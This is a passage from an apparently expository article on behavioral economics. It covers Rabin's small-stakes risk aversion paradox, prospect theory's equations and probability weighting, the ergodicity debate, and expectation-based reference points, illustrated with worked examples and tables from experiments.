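Cox and Sadiraj accept the derivation but deny that it refutes expected utility theory. The theory's axioms, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formulated in the 1940s, concern preferences among lotteries over "prizes", which can be either levels of wealth or changes in it. Economists who study auctions routinely use a utility of income, which depends only on what the bidder gains or loses. In such a model, refusing the $100 bet at every level of wealth constrains only one small stretch of the curve, so the derivation cannot extend to larger bets.

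Cox and Sadiraj, for example, use a utility of income μ(y) = y^0.9 for incomes of at least 1, continued as a straight line for smaller incomes and for losses. In a 50–50 bet, a person with this utility will risk losing $100 only for a gain of at least $149, so they refuse a gain of only $110. But they will risk $1,680 for a gain of $3,412, so this utility produces caution about small bets without unreasonable caution about large ones.

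Rubinstein, in *Comments on the Risk and Time Preferences in Economics*, makes the same point about the axioms. Rabin's argument relies on an extra assumption, asset integration. Rubinstein finds it plausible that someone with $1,000 would refuse an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11, but that the same person, starting with nothing, would prefer an even chance of $990 or $1,011 to a sure $1,000. The prizes in the second choice are so similar that the person might choose the option with the higher average.

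This objection is about what counts as "expected utility", and it doesn't weaken the case that people value changes in wealth. Cox and Sadiraj's utility of income depends on gains and losses measured from zero. In their more general model, utility depends separately on initial wealth and on income, much like Kahneman and Tversky's image of a book in which each page gives the value function for one level of assets. Both models drop asset integration. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, combined a risk experiment in Paraguay with a survey of the participants' incomes. The farmers' choices better fit a model in which they evaluated the gamble on its own than one in which they added it to what they already had.

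Rubinstein also points out a problem with theories that value changes instead of final wealth. Suppose the person who started with nothing chooses the gamble between $990 and $1,011, but receives it in two stages. They first get $1,000 and then, just before the coin toss for −$10 or +$11, may back out. With $1,000 in hand, they now want to back out. Their preferences over changes don't determine whether they will stick to the plan, so the theory needs further assumptions about such conflicts.

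Rubinstein also doesn't think an absurd conclusion is reason enough to abandon a theory. In *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist* (2006), he constructs a parallel theorem about patience, in which a man called Adam cannot store apples. Whenever Adam has none, he would give up two apples tomorrow for one today, and whenever he has one, he would give up one tomorrow for a second today. If his preferences over dated apples never change, he must prefer a single apple now to an apple a day from day 18 for the rest of his life. Rubinstein suspects that every set of assumptions produces something absurd when applied far outside the context it was conceived for. That is a fair defence of expected utility as a limited tool, but it doesn't make the curvature of utility over wealth a good explanation of why people refuse small bets.

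### Calibration without losses

Cox and Sadiraj's second objection also applies to prospect theory. Suppose someone prefers a sure gain of x to an even chance of x − 100 or x + 110, for every x above 100. All the outcomes are gains, so loss aversion doesn't affect the choice. If the person's value curve is concave over gains and they weight outcomes by their actual probabilities, the same derivation applies to that curve, and they must prefer a sure $6,000 to an even chance of $4,000 or any other sum, however large.

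Decision weights can explain some of this caution without curvature. In the 1992 version of prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman estimated that people give a weight of about .42 to an even chance of the larger of two gains, and .58 to the smaller. The possible extra $110 then counts for .42 × 110 = 46.2, against .58 × 100 = 58 for the possible $100 shortfall, so a person with a straight value function would take the sure sum. Without curvature, the German students' choices require a weight of at most .476 on the larger gain, and the estimate of .42 is below that limit. The two Indian groups' choices require at most .40 and .36, so these groups must have given the larger gain less weight than estimated or had some curvature as well.

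This protection is incomplete, because the weights cannot explain why someone would refuse a sufficiently attractive gamble. With Tversky and Kahneman's weights, an even chance of x − 75 or x + 110 is attractive enough. Anyone who refuses it for every x above 75 must also refuse to risk more than $1,850 of a sure gain, however much they might win. Cox and Sadiraj leave open whether people do refuse it. Sadiraj shows in *Probabilistic Risk Attitudes and Local Risk Aversion* that using decision weights to explain caution about small stakes can create its own paradox, because the weights may have to distort probabilities extremely.

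The value function's concavity for gains therefore cannot explain much caution about small sums, for the same reason that the curvature of utility over wealth cannot. Prospect theory can explain more of this caution only because it includes other sources of caution.

### Other theories of final wealth

Decision weights could also explain caution about small bets while still defining utility over final wealth. In the economist Menahem Yaari's theory, utility rises in a straight line with wealth, and all caution comes from weights that depend on how an outcome ranks among the others. With a weight of .42 on the better outcome, a person refuses the $100 bet but accepts any even-odds bet whose gain is more than about 1.4 times its loss. Rabin's theorem doesn't apply to this theory because its utility function has no curvature.

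Safra and Segal examine which other theories of final wealth escape Rabin's argument. The 2006 version of their paper covers many smooth theories, meaning roughly those that behave like expected utility theory for small variations around any given gamble, with a utility curve specific to that gamble. If such a theory implies rejecting small bets over a range of wealth, so does this local curve, provided that local risk aversion changes in a consistent direction from gamble to gamble. Rabin's argument then applies to the local curve, so the theory as a whole also implies absurd refusals of large, favorable bets.

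The exceptions have kinks, as in a version of Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion where money below a gamble's certainty equivalent counts twice as much as money above it. A person who follows this theory refuses to risk $100 for less than $200 at even odds, but accepts any even-odds bet that pays more than twice the possible loss. The person in the simple loss-averse example behaves the same way, but Gul's theory uses only final wealth. Its kink can move from one gamble to another because each gamble has its own certainty equivalent.

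These exceptions have difficulty explaining caution about small bets once people's other risks count. Suppose someone's savings might end the year several thousand dollars up or down. A theory of final wealth has to add the $100 bet to each possible total. Most of these totals are so far from the kink that winning or losing $100 rarely crosses it, and the bet hardly changes how the totals rank. The bet becomes a small, favourable addition to a large risk, so the theory implies that the person should take it. *Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* (2020) notes that the problem extends to prospect theory itself if people apply it to all their risks together. Explaining the caution then requires both a moving kink and narrow framing, the habit of evaluating a bet on its own. Kahneman and Tversky's respondents did something similar when they ignored the first stage of the two-stage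 game. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) suggests one reason for narrow framing, which is that the outcomes of the bet at hand come to mind more easily than background wealth.

In the published version of their article (2008), Safra and Segal used such background risks to extend their claim to non-expected-utility theories in general. Wakker objected that they assume people will refuse the small bet whatever other risks they face, which he considers implausible. If he is right, decision weights over final wealth could still explain the caution, and only an experiment can show whether they do.

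### Testing the causes separately

Such an experiment appeared in 2019. The experimenters first offered 77 students at Erasmus University Rotterdam, most of them in finance, a bet to lose €10 or win €11 at even odds. They then changed the odds to remove the effect of decision weights. For each student, they measured the chance of winning at which the better and the worse outcome received equal weight, and offered the same stakes at that chance. They did this once as a theory of final wealth requires, and once with the separate weights for gains and losses that prospect theory allows.

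| Choice | Share who refused the gamble |
|---|---|
| Lose €10 or win €11, at even odds | 88% |
| The same sums, corrected for weights over final wealth (average chance of winning 63%) | 74% |
| The same sums, corrected for separate weights for gains and losses (average chance 52%) | 87% |
| Starting with €11: no change, or lose €10 or win €11 | 78% |
| Starting with €1: €10 for certain, or €21 or nothing | 62% |

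Almost three quarters of the students still refused the bet when they had, on average, a 63% chance of winning. Decision weights applied to final wealth can't explain these refusals, and neither can utility curvature, because the students' utility for such small sums was linear. Their measured loss aversion of about 2 is more than enough to explain them.

The last two rows are a direct test of reference dependence. As in the 1979 gift problems, both choices lead to the same outcomes, here €11 for certain or a gamble between €1 and €22, with the same odds for each student. They differ only in whether the worse outcome looks like a loss. Fewer students refused the gamble when it didn't, and the difference of 16 percentage points was statistically significant.

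The direct test supports a weaker conclusion than the experimenters' claim that loss aversion is the only cause of Rabin's paradox, because 62% still refused when nothing looked like a loss. The experimenters expected some of these refusals, since people tend to underweight the larger of two gains and the odds in this choice did not correct for that. Some students may also have treated the sure €10 as their reference point. The sums were small, and any losses came out of a €10 participation fee. Still, the experiment rules out the main rival explanation based on final wealth for these students, and it shows a shift in choices that no theory of final wealth can explain.

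### Growth instead of utility

In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), the physicist Ole Peters rejects the usual starting point for all these theories, which is to average over possible outcomes. He argues that economists should instead ask how one person's wealth grows over time. The two approaches can give very different results. Suppose each toss of a coin raises your wealth by 50% or lowers it by 40%. On average wealth grows by 5% per toss, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical long run has about as many heads as tails, and each pair multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% per toss. A few extremely lucky players account for the favourable average. This process is not ergodic, meaning that its average over possible outcomes differs from its average over time.

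To get the fastest long-run growth, a person should maximize the expected logarithm of wealth when gains and losses multiply wealth, and expected wealth when they add or subtract fixed sums. Peters thus arrives at Bernoulli's curve without assuming anything about how people feel about money, so his theory can't explain why people reject Rabin's $100 bet. Under the theory, anyone who faces fixed sums should accept the bet, and so should anyone who follows the logarithmic rule and has more than $1,100. The theory can't explain the gift problems either, because two gambles that start from the same wealth and end at the same levels have the same growth rate.

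Peters's theory makes the distinctive prediction that people's caution should depend on how their wealth changes over time. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) tested this with 18 people in Copenhagen in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*. On one day, gambles added or subtracted fixed sums from a starting balance of about $155, and on another day they multiplied it. Each participant made 312 choices a day, and ten of the chosen gambles counted at the end. The researchers fitted a utility curve whose risk aversion is 0 for a straight line and 1 for a logarithm. Risk aversion was on average 1.00 higher when gambles multiplied wealth than when they added to it or subtracted from it, as the theory predicts.

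Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, criticized both the theory and an early version of this experiment. They argued that expected utility theory concerns choices between probability distributions, including choices made only once, and assumes nothing about averages over time. They also constructed a case where the average growth rate is a bad guide to choice. Process A divides a fortune of $10,000 by 1,000 in each of three rounds, leaving less than a cent. Process B multiplies it by ten in each round, except for a one-in-10,000 chance of a loss so extreme that the average growth rate is lower than A's. Virtually everyone would choose B, because it leaves the person with $10 million in more than 99.9% of cases.

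Doctor and colleagues objected that the experiment's analysis treated each round as a separate payment, although participants received only a final sum. The results of multiplication are also harder to predict, and people tend to be more cautious when they are unsure of the odds. The comparison used a version of prospect theory without decision weights, which matter even at 50–50 odds.

Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, including Peters, answered part of this criticism with a preregistered experiment in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (2026). Participants could always see their balance, which was updated after every choice. All 58 were more risk averse when gambles multiplied their balance. This makes uncertainty about the running balance a less likely explanation. However, the experiment compared Peters's theory only with a utility curve that stays the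 same in both conditions, again applied round by round, and not with prospect theory. Participants also could not lose their own money.

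## What exactly does prospect theory compute?

Prospect theory divides a choice into two phases. In the editing phase, people simplify the options and decide what counts as a gain or a loss. In the evaluation phase, they assign a value to each edited option and choose the one with the highest value. Only the evaluation phase has equations, so the theory gives no prediction until someone specifies how people edited the options.

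### Editing the options

Kahneman and Tversky describe five main ways in which people rework a gamble before they evaluate it.

| Operation | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Treat each outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point | A person who owns 5,000 and may end up with 6,000 sees a gain of 1,000 |
| Combination | Add up the chances of identical outcomes | Two separate 25% chances of 200 become a 50% chance of 200 |
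| Segregation | Set aside whatever is certain | An 80% chance of 300 and a 20% chance of 200 become a sure 200 and an 80% chance of 100 more |
| Cancellation | Ignore what the options share | Respondents disregard the gift in Problems 11 and 12 |
| Simplification | Round the numbers and drop very unlikely outcomes | A 49% chance of 101 becomes an even chance of 100 |

People also look for dominated options and reject them without further thought. One gamble dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching any given sum, and a better chance of reaching some sums.

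The result can depend on the order of these operations. Suppose one gamble offers a 20% chance of 500 and a 49% chance of 101, and another offers a 15% chance of 500 and a 51% chance of 99. Someone who first rounds the second part of each gamble to an even chance of 100 will see that the first gamble is better. Someone who looks for dominance before rounding may miss it. Kahneman and Tversky set this difficulty aside by using problems that people could plausibly edit in only one way. Thirteen years later, *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) still contained no formal theory of editing. Without one, prospect theory is harder to refute, because a choice that contradicts its equations may only mean that people edited the options differently.

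### The 1979 equations

The original equations cover gambles with at most two outcomes other than zero. Let a gamble pay x with probability p, y with probability q, and otherwise nothing. If it can pay nothing, or if one outcome is a gain and the other a loss, its value is

V = w(p)v(x) + w(q)v(y).

Here v is the value function, with v(0) = 0, and w is the probability weighting function, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. The formula resembles expected utility, but v applies to changes instead of total wealth, and decision weights replace the probabilities.

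A different rule applies when both outcomes are gains or both are losses and one of them must occur. If x is the more extreme outcome, then

V = v(y) + w(p)[v(x) − v(y)].

A gamble with a 25% chance of 400 and a 75% chance of 100 is therefore worth v(100) + w(.25)[v(400) − v(100)]. The person treats the 100 as already secured and applies a decision weight only to the added value of winning 400 instead.

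The second rule prevents the absurd result that a gamble is worth less than its worst outcome. al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2010) show in *Probability Weighting Functions* that this can happen if people weight every outcome separately and the weights add up to less than 1. For example, if each outcome of an even chance of 100 or 101 gets a weight of .42, the gamble would be worth about as much as a sure 83.

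### The shape of the value function

The three properties of the value function rest on different evidence. The gift problems support the claim that people measure value from a reference point. This claim is an approximation, because the value of a change also depends somewhat on existing wealth.

Kahneman and Tversky inferred the curvature from Problem 13, in which 82% of 68 people preferred a gamble with a 25% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 2,000 to a 25% chance of 6,000. In the 1979 equation, w(.25) multiplies every value and cancels out, which leaves

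v(6,000) < v(4,000) + v(2,000).

Going from 4,000 to 6,000 therefore adds less value than going from nothing to 2,000. When the sums were losses, 70% of 64 people preferred the 25% chance of losing 6,000, so two smaller losses were worse than a single large loss with the same total. This pattern, in which each additional amount matters less as a gain or loss grows, is called diminishing sensitivity.

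The greater steepness for losses follows from the observation that most people dislike an even chance of winning or losing the same sum, and dislike it more as the stake grows. Kahneman and Tversky give no percentages for this. If a stake of y is preferable to a larger stake of x, the weight w(.5) again cancels out, and

v(y) + v(−y) > v(x) + v(−x).

Setting y to zero gives v(x) < −v(−x), so a loss counts for more than an equal gain. Letting y approach x shows that the curve is steeper at −x than at x.

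Particular needs can change this shape. Someone who needs $60,000 to buy a house may value the last few thousand dollars especially highly, and a loss that would force someone to sell their home may hurt far more than a slightly smaller one. Kahneman and Tversky expected such exceptions to be more common for losses, because large losses often force people to change how they live.

### Why the weights differ from probabilities

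A decision weight measures how much the chance of an outcome affects the appeal of a gamble, not how likely a person thinks the outcome is. Someone may know that a coin lands heads half the time and still give a prize for heads a weight below .50.

Choices again provide the evidence for unequal weighting. In Problem 14, 72% of 72 people preferred a one-in-1,000 chance of winning 5,000 to a sure gain of 5, which is the gamble's expected value. A concave value function makes the gamble less attractive, so w(.001) must be larger than .001 to explain this preference. With losses, 83% preferred a sure loss of 5 to a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000, which also implies that w(.001) is larger than .001 if the value function is convex for losses.

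Larger probabilities tend to receive too little weight. Kahneman and Tversky showed this with a version of a problem by the economist Maurice Allais. Of 72 people, 82% preferred 2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The researchers then removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options. That left a 34% chance of 2,400 or a 33% chance of 2,500, and 83% chose the 2,500. Under expected utility theory, removing the same thing from both options cannot reverse a preference. In prospect theory, the two majorities imply

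[1 − w(.66)]v(2,400) > w(.33)v(2,500) > w(.34)v(2,400),

so w(.66) + w(.34) < 1. The weights of two complementary chances add up to less than the weight of certainty.

Decision weights can also explain the reversal that Markowitz's use of plain probabilities ruled out. Most people preferred a chance of winning 3,000 to half that chance of winning 6,000 when both chances were large, but not when both were tiny. These choices are consistent if halving a large probability reduces its weight by a greater proportion than halving a tiny one.

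### Weighting ranks instead of single outcomes

Weighting each probability separately can make a worse gamble look better. Suppose gamble A offers a 10% chance of 100, and gamble B offers a 5% chance of 100 and a 5% chance of 99. A dominates B. But on the weighting curve Tversky and Kahneman later estimated, w(.10) is .19 and w(.05) is .13. In the 1979 equation, A is worth .19·v(100), and B is worth .13·v(100) + .13·v(99), or roughly .26·v(100).

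Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, explains why a gamble's value jumps when a tiny change in its payoffs makes two outcomes equal. While the outcomes differ even slightly, each has its own weight. Once they are equal, people combine them and weight their total probability instead. Kahneman and Tversky showed that only an essentially linear weighting function avoids this problem.

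In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky dealt with this problem by assuming that people notice dominated options and discard them during editing. This rules out a direct choice of B over A. But under the theory, B is worth about as much as a sure 22 and A about as much as a sure 15, so a person could still prefer B to a sure 18, and a sure 18 to A.

The problem grows with the number of outcomes. Fennema and Wakker (1997), in *Original and Cumulative Prospect Theory*, consider a gamble with twenty equally likely outcomes, ranging from a $10 loss to a $180 gain in steps of $10. Its expected value is $85. Each outcome has a 5% chance, so separate weighting overweights all of them. With the 1992 estimates, the gamble would be worth about $244, more than its largest prize.

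The 1992 version, cumulative prospect theory, avoids these results by applying w to the probability of receiving a given gain *or anything better*. It builds on a method that the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982. If the gains in order from best to worst have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the weight of the i-th gain is

w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁).

Take a gamble that pays 300, 200 or 100:

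| Outcome | Probability | Chance of this or better | Decision weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | .25 | .25 | w(.25) = .29 |
| 200 | .50 | .75 | w(.75) − w(.25) = .57 − .29 = .28 |
| 100 | .25 | 1.00 | 1 − w(.75) = 1 − .57 = .43 |

The weights add up to 1, however many gains there are. The most likely outcome has the smallest weight because it is in the middle, while the best and worst outcomes have weights above their probabilities. In Fennema and Wakker's example, the $180 prize still has a weight of .13, but the $100 prize has a weight of only about .025, half its probability. Lowering one payoff can no longer raise the value of a gamble. If a payoff of 100 falls to 99 and then to 98, the weights stay the same and the value declines smoothly.

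For losses, the ranking starts with the largest loss, and a separate weighting function, w⁻, replaces the function w⁺ used for gains. Tversky and Kahneman illustrate this with a gamble in which a player rolls a die once, winning that number of dollars if it is even and losing that number if it is odd. The $6 gain has the weight w⁺(1/6), the $4 gain has w⁺(1/3) − w⁺(1/6), and the $5 loss has w⁻(1/6). The gamble's value is the sum of the values of its gain part and its loss part, and the weights in such mixed gambles need not add up to 1.

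For gambles with two outcomes, the two versions agree if the same weighting function applies to gains and losses. The 1979 rule for all-gain gambles already gave the better outcome a weight of w(p) and the worse one 1 − w(p), as the ranking method does. The newer version, cumulative prospect theory, handles any number of outcomes, but it can no longer explain why people in some experiments choose a dominated gamble when the dominance is hard to see.

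### The weighting curve and the 1992 estimates

Tversky and Kahneman explain the shapes of both the weighting function and the value function by diminishing sensitivity. The value function has one natural boundary, the reference point, while probability has two, impossibility and certainty. A change in probability matters less the farther it is from either boundary. The weighting function is therefore steep near 0, flat in the middle and steep again near 1, which gives it an inverse S shape.

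With Kahneman and Tversky's estimates for gains, raising a chance of winning from 0 to 10% adds .19 to its weight, and raising it from 90% to 100% adds .29, but raising it from 30% to 40% adds only .05. They had earlier made the same point with an example by the economist Richard Zeckhauser. People forced to play Russian roulette would pay more to remove the only bullet than to reduce the number of bullets from four to three, although both lower the chance of death by one sixth.

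To estimate the curves, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford and paid each $25 for three one-hour sessions. The gambles were imaginary. A computer showed a gamble beside seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second list with more closely spaced amounts then narrowed down the certainty equivalent. The students did this for 28 gambles with gains and 28 with losses, and answered eight further problems, most of which mixed gains and losses.

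Multiplying all sums in a gamble by the same factor multiplied its certainty equivalent by roughly that factor. This property implies a value function made of two power curves:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses.

For the weights, the researchers chose a formula with a single parameter:

w⁺(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ).

The function for losses, w⁻, has the same form with δ in place of γ. If γ or δ is 1, the weights equal the probabilities, and lower values bend the curve more. The median estimates were .88 for both α and β, 2.25 for λ, .61 for γ and .69 for δ. With an exponent of .88, the value function curves only slightly, since doubling a gain multiplies its value by 1.84.

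These numbers have become the standard illustration of the theory, but each is a separate median from a small group, so together they may not describe any one person. They imply that someone would need a possible gain of about $274 to accept an even chance of losing $100, whereas the students' median answer was $202.

The estimates also fail to reproduce some of the 1979 choices. In Problem 7, they give the 45% chance of 6,000 a value of 835 and the 90% chance of 3,000 a value of 817, yet 86% of respondents chose the second. They get Problem 13 wrong as well, because ranking reduces the weight of the 2,000 prize from .29 to .13. With these weights, the majority's choices would require an exponent below about .63 for gains and below about .71 in the corresponding problem for losses. These answers still imply a curved value function under the new weighting method, but one with much more curvature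 than the 1992 median estimate.

Later studies do find more curvature on average. In *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers. Their averages correspond to exponents of about .67 for gains and .71 for losses. Average sensitivity to probability was .68, where 1 would mean no flattening in the middle. The estimates varied widely, and how researchers elicited choices predicted them better than any other feature of a study. For loss aversion, Brown, Imai and colleagues found a mean λ of 1.955 across 607 estimates, somewhat below the 1992 value.

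### The gift problems worked out

We can apply the 1992 estimates to Problems 11 and 12, in which most people took a sure gain of 500 but gambled to avoid a sure loss of 500. The calculation leaves out the gift because respondents ignore it. At even odds, the decision weight w⁺(.5) is .421 for gains, and w⁻(.5) is .454 for losses.

| | Gamble | Sure option |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 11 | .421 × 1,000^.88 ≈ 184 | 500^.88 ≈ 237 |
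| Problem 12 | −2.25 × .454 × 1,000^.88 ≈ −446 | −2.25 × 500^.88 ≈ −534 |

The sure gain has the higher value in Problem 11 and the gamble has the higher value in Problem 12, which matches the majority's choice in each problem. The gamble in Problem 11 is equivalent to a sure gain of about 374, and the gamble in Problem 12 is equivalent to a sure loss of about 408.

A value function made of two straight lines, one for gains and a steeper one for losses, gives the same choices as a curved one. These choices therefore don't show that the function is concave for gains and convex for losses. If v(x) = x for gains, the gamble in Problem 11 is worth 421 and the sure gain 500. If v(x) = 2.25x for losses, the gamble in Problem 12 is worth −1,021 and the sure loss −1,125. The decision weights on the possible gain and the possible loss are both below one half, which makes the gain less attractive and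 the loss less threatening.

Curvature without decision weights would also be enough to make people prefer the sure gain. In Problem 11, the gamble would then have a value of 218, against 237 for the sure gain. In money, the gamble's worth falls from 500 to 421 with the weights alone, to 455 with the curvature alone, and to 374 with both. By these estimates, the weights contribute more to people's caution than the value function does.

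Loss aversion plays no part, because λ multiplies both options in Problem 12 and cancels out. The two problems therefore establish that people use a reference point, but not that the value function is curved or that losses count for more than gains. Even with a straight value function, the theory needs the reference point here, because it determines whether the higher or lower final wealth counts for less. Both gambles end with the same two levels of wealth, but the higher level receives the weight of .421 in Problem 11, while the lower level receives the weight of .454 in Problem 12.

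The weights at even odds are uncertain. Imai and colleagues found that the weighting curve is on average neither unusually high nor unusually low. Their averages give a w(.5) between about .45 and just under .50, depending on the formula. At the upper end, a straight value function would still favour the majority's choices, but only barely.

Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged in 1979 that decision weights alone could produce both caution over gains and risk seeking over losses. To support a curved value function, they cited five earlier studies of 30 business decision makers, most of whom had concave utility for gains and convex utility for losses. But those studies derived utility from choices by assuming that people weight outcomes by their probabilities, so any effect of decision weights would have appeared as curvature in the utility function.

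### The fourfold pattern

People's attitude to risk depends on both functions together. Consider a chance p of winning x, compared with its expected value, px, for certain. The gamble is better if w⁺(p)v(x) is greater than v(px). For a power function, v(px)/v(x) equals p^.88, whatever the size of the prize, so a person seeks risk over gains when

w⁺(p) > p^.88.

For losses the condition is reversed, and a person seeks risk when w⁻(p) is less than p^.88. Since p^.88 is greater than p for any probability between 0 and 1, a small chance of winning is attractive only if it is overweighted enough to outweigh the curvature of v. With the 1992 estimates, a person switches from risk seeking to risk aversion over gains as the probability rises past about one in four, and makes the opposite switch over losses at almost the same point.

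This gives four combinations, which Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern. The table compares the certainty equivalents implied by the formulas with the students' median answers.

| Gamble | Decision weight | p^.88 | Formula | Students | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | .13 | .07 | $10 | $14 | Seeking |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | .79 | .96 | $77 | $78 | Averse |
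| 5% chance of losing $100 | .11 | .07 | −$8 | −$8 | Averse |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | .85 | .96 | −$83 | −$84 | Seeking |

People value a 5% chance of winning $100 at more than its expected value of $5, so they would pay $5 or even more for such a lottery ticket. They would also pay more than $5 to eliminate a 5% chance of losing $100, as buyers of insurance do. In both cases, people overweight the small probability enough to overcome the opposite effect of the value function's curvature. When the gains or losses are likely, probability weighting and curvature influence choices in the same direction.

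The researchers fitted the formulas to the same students' answers, so the close match is not an independent test. But the pattern doesn't depend on the formulas, and 22 of the 25 students showed all four parts of it. For probabilities of at least 50%, every student was mostly risk averse over gains and mostly risk seeking over losses. Their choices were much more uniform than those in the larger studies of the 1979 problems, perhaps because these students faced many similar gambles and chose from finely graded lists.

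An experiment with large real payments supports one part of the pattern. Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata let students in Beijing earn about three times their normal monthly income in a single session. Even at these stakes, the students on average valued a 5% chance of winning at three times its expected value. Contrary to the pattern, they showed little risk aversion when the chance of winning was moderate or high. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to the use of selling prices, which tend to be higher than certainty equivalents inferred from choices.

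The formulas are least reliable for very rare events. Tversky and Kahneman recommend their weighting formula only for probabilities between .05 and .95. For the one-in-1,000 chance of 5,000 in Problem 14, the formula gives a certainty equivalent of about 41, eight times the expected value. But people sometimes ignore small risks altogether. al-Nowaihi and Dhami cite research by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues (1978), who kept the expected loss constant and found that far fewer people bought insurance once the probability of the loss fell below a certain point, even at subsidized prices. The weighting curve implies that insurance should become more attractive as a disaster becomes rarer. Prospect theory can explain the refusals only by assuming that people discard the possibility of disaster during editing, and it doesn't specify how unlikely an event must be before they do.

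## Where does the reference point lie?

Applying prospect theory to a choice requires first deciding which outcomes count as gains and which as losses. Kahneman and Tversky usually measured from current wealth, but they described a case in which this may be wrong. A person has lost 2,000 in a business venture and now chooses between a sure gain of 1,000 and an even chance of winning 2,000 or nothing. If they have come to terms with the loss, they see only possible gains, but if they still measure from their wealth before the venture, they see a choice between a sure loss of 1,000 and an even chance of losing 2,000 or nothing.

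The table applies the 1992 estimates to these two ways of coding the problem and to two others.

| Reference point | Sure option | Gamble, at even odds | Value of sure option | Value of gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current wealth | +1,000 | +2,000 or 0 | 437 | 338 |
| Wealth before the venture | −1,000 | 0 or −2,000 | −982 | −821 |
| A profit of 1,000 on the venture | −2,000 | −1,000 or −3,000 | −1,808 | −1,709 |
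| The sure 1,000 on offer | 0 | +1,000 or −1,000 | 0 | −262 |

The money and the odds are the same in every row, but the theory predicts the sure option in the first and last rows and the gamble in the other two. In the third row, the person had expected a profit of 1,000 or had made it a goal. In the last row, the person treats the 1,000 on offer as already theirs, so the gamble puts it at risk.

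In other examples from Kahneman and Tversky, people measure gains and losses from what they expected. An unexpected tax deduction from a monthly pay cheque feels like a loss, although the worker still has more money than the day before. An entrepreneur who gets through a slump better than the competition may see a small loss as a gain.

They also proved that failing to adapt to a loss makes people more willing to gamble. If a bet is only just acceptable to someone at their reference point, they will strictly prefer it to staying put after a loss smaller than the possible win, as long as they still measure from where they were before the loss. By the 1992 estimates, an even chance of winning $274 or losing $100 is just acceptable. For someone who is $100 down and has not adapted, refusing this bet has a value of −129. Accepting it means ending up either $174 ahead or $200 behind, which has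 a value of −69. The bet is more attractive after the loss because part of the win cancels that loss, which is worth more than an equal gain, and because the second $100 lost hurts less than the first.

As evidence, Kahneman and Tversky cited the finding that people at the races bet more on long shots as the day goes on, when most of them have lost money. This fits the theory, but nobody measured the bettors' reference points.

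### What people expected

Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, replaced case-by-case judgement with the rule that the reference point is what a person recently expected to happen. They argue that most experiments that seem to show that the reference point is current wealth or possessions are also consistent with this rule, because the participants probably expected to keep what they had. But an employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 has a loss relative to expectations, even though the salary adds to their wealth. Similarly, someone who misses a concert they had planned to attend feels a loss that someone who never planned to go does not, although neither has lost anything they owned.

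In the model, people care about outcomes themselves as well as about gains and losses. If c is what a person gets and r is what they expected, their utility is

u(c|r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r)).

The term m(c) is consumption utility, the ordinary satisfaction from having something. The function μ adds gain–loss utility. In its simplest form, μ(x) is ηx for a gain and ηλx for a loss, where η is the importance of gains and losses compared with consumption. The person makes a separate comparison for each good, so buying something can be a gain in goods and a loss in money. If the expectation was uncertain, the person compares the outcome with everything that might have happened and averages the results. For someone who expected an even chance of $0 or $100, getting $50 is partly a gain, compared with $0, and partly a loss, compared with $100. Kőszegi and Rabin use plain probabilities instead of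 decision weights.

The model also requires expectations to be realistic. A person can only expect to do something that they would want to do once they expected it. Kőszegi and Rabin call a plan that meets this requirement a personal equilibrium.

Their example is a woman shopping for shoes. Suppose the shoes are worth $100 to her, she knows that the price is $120, η is 1 and λ is 3. A dollar gained then counts as 2 (its consumption utility of 1 plus 1 for the gain), and a dollar lost counts as 4 (1 plus 3 for the loss), so losses count twice as much as gains overall.

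- If she expected to buy, buying gives her 100 − 120 = −20. Not buying saves $120 but means losing the shoes, which gives 120 − 3 × 100 = −180. She buys.
- If she expected not to buy, not buying gives her 0. Buying gives 100 − 120, plus a gain of 100 in shoes and a loss of 3 × 120 in money, for a total of −280. She doesn't buy.

Both plans are personal equilibria, and the same is true at any known price between $50 and $200. To get a single prediction, Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people choose the plan with the highest expected utility. Here, that plan is not to buy. Under this assumption, called preferred personal equilibrium, she buys only if the price is at most $100. Gains and losses therefore don't affect her choice when she knows the price in advance.

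Her expectations do have an effect when the price is uncertain. Suppose she expected the shoes either to be free or to cost more than she would ever pay, but finds them at some price in between. She will pay up to $55 if she had expected a 10% chance of getting them free, and up to $95 if she had expected a 90% chance, because leaving without them is then a bigger loss. Expecting a low price can also make her less willing to buy. She would pay up to $120 if she had been sure of a price of $40, but only $100 if she had been sure of getting the shoes free, because then the whole price is an unexpected loss.

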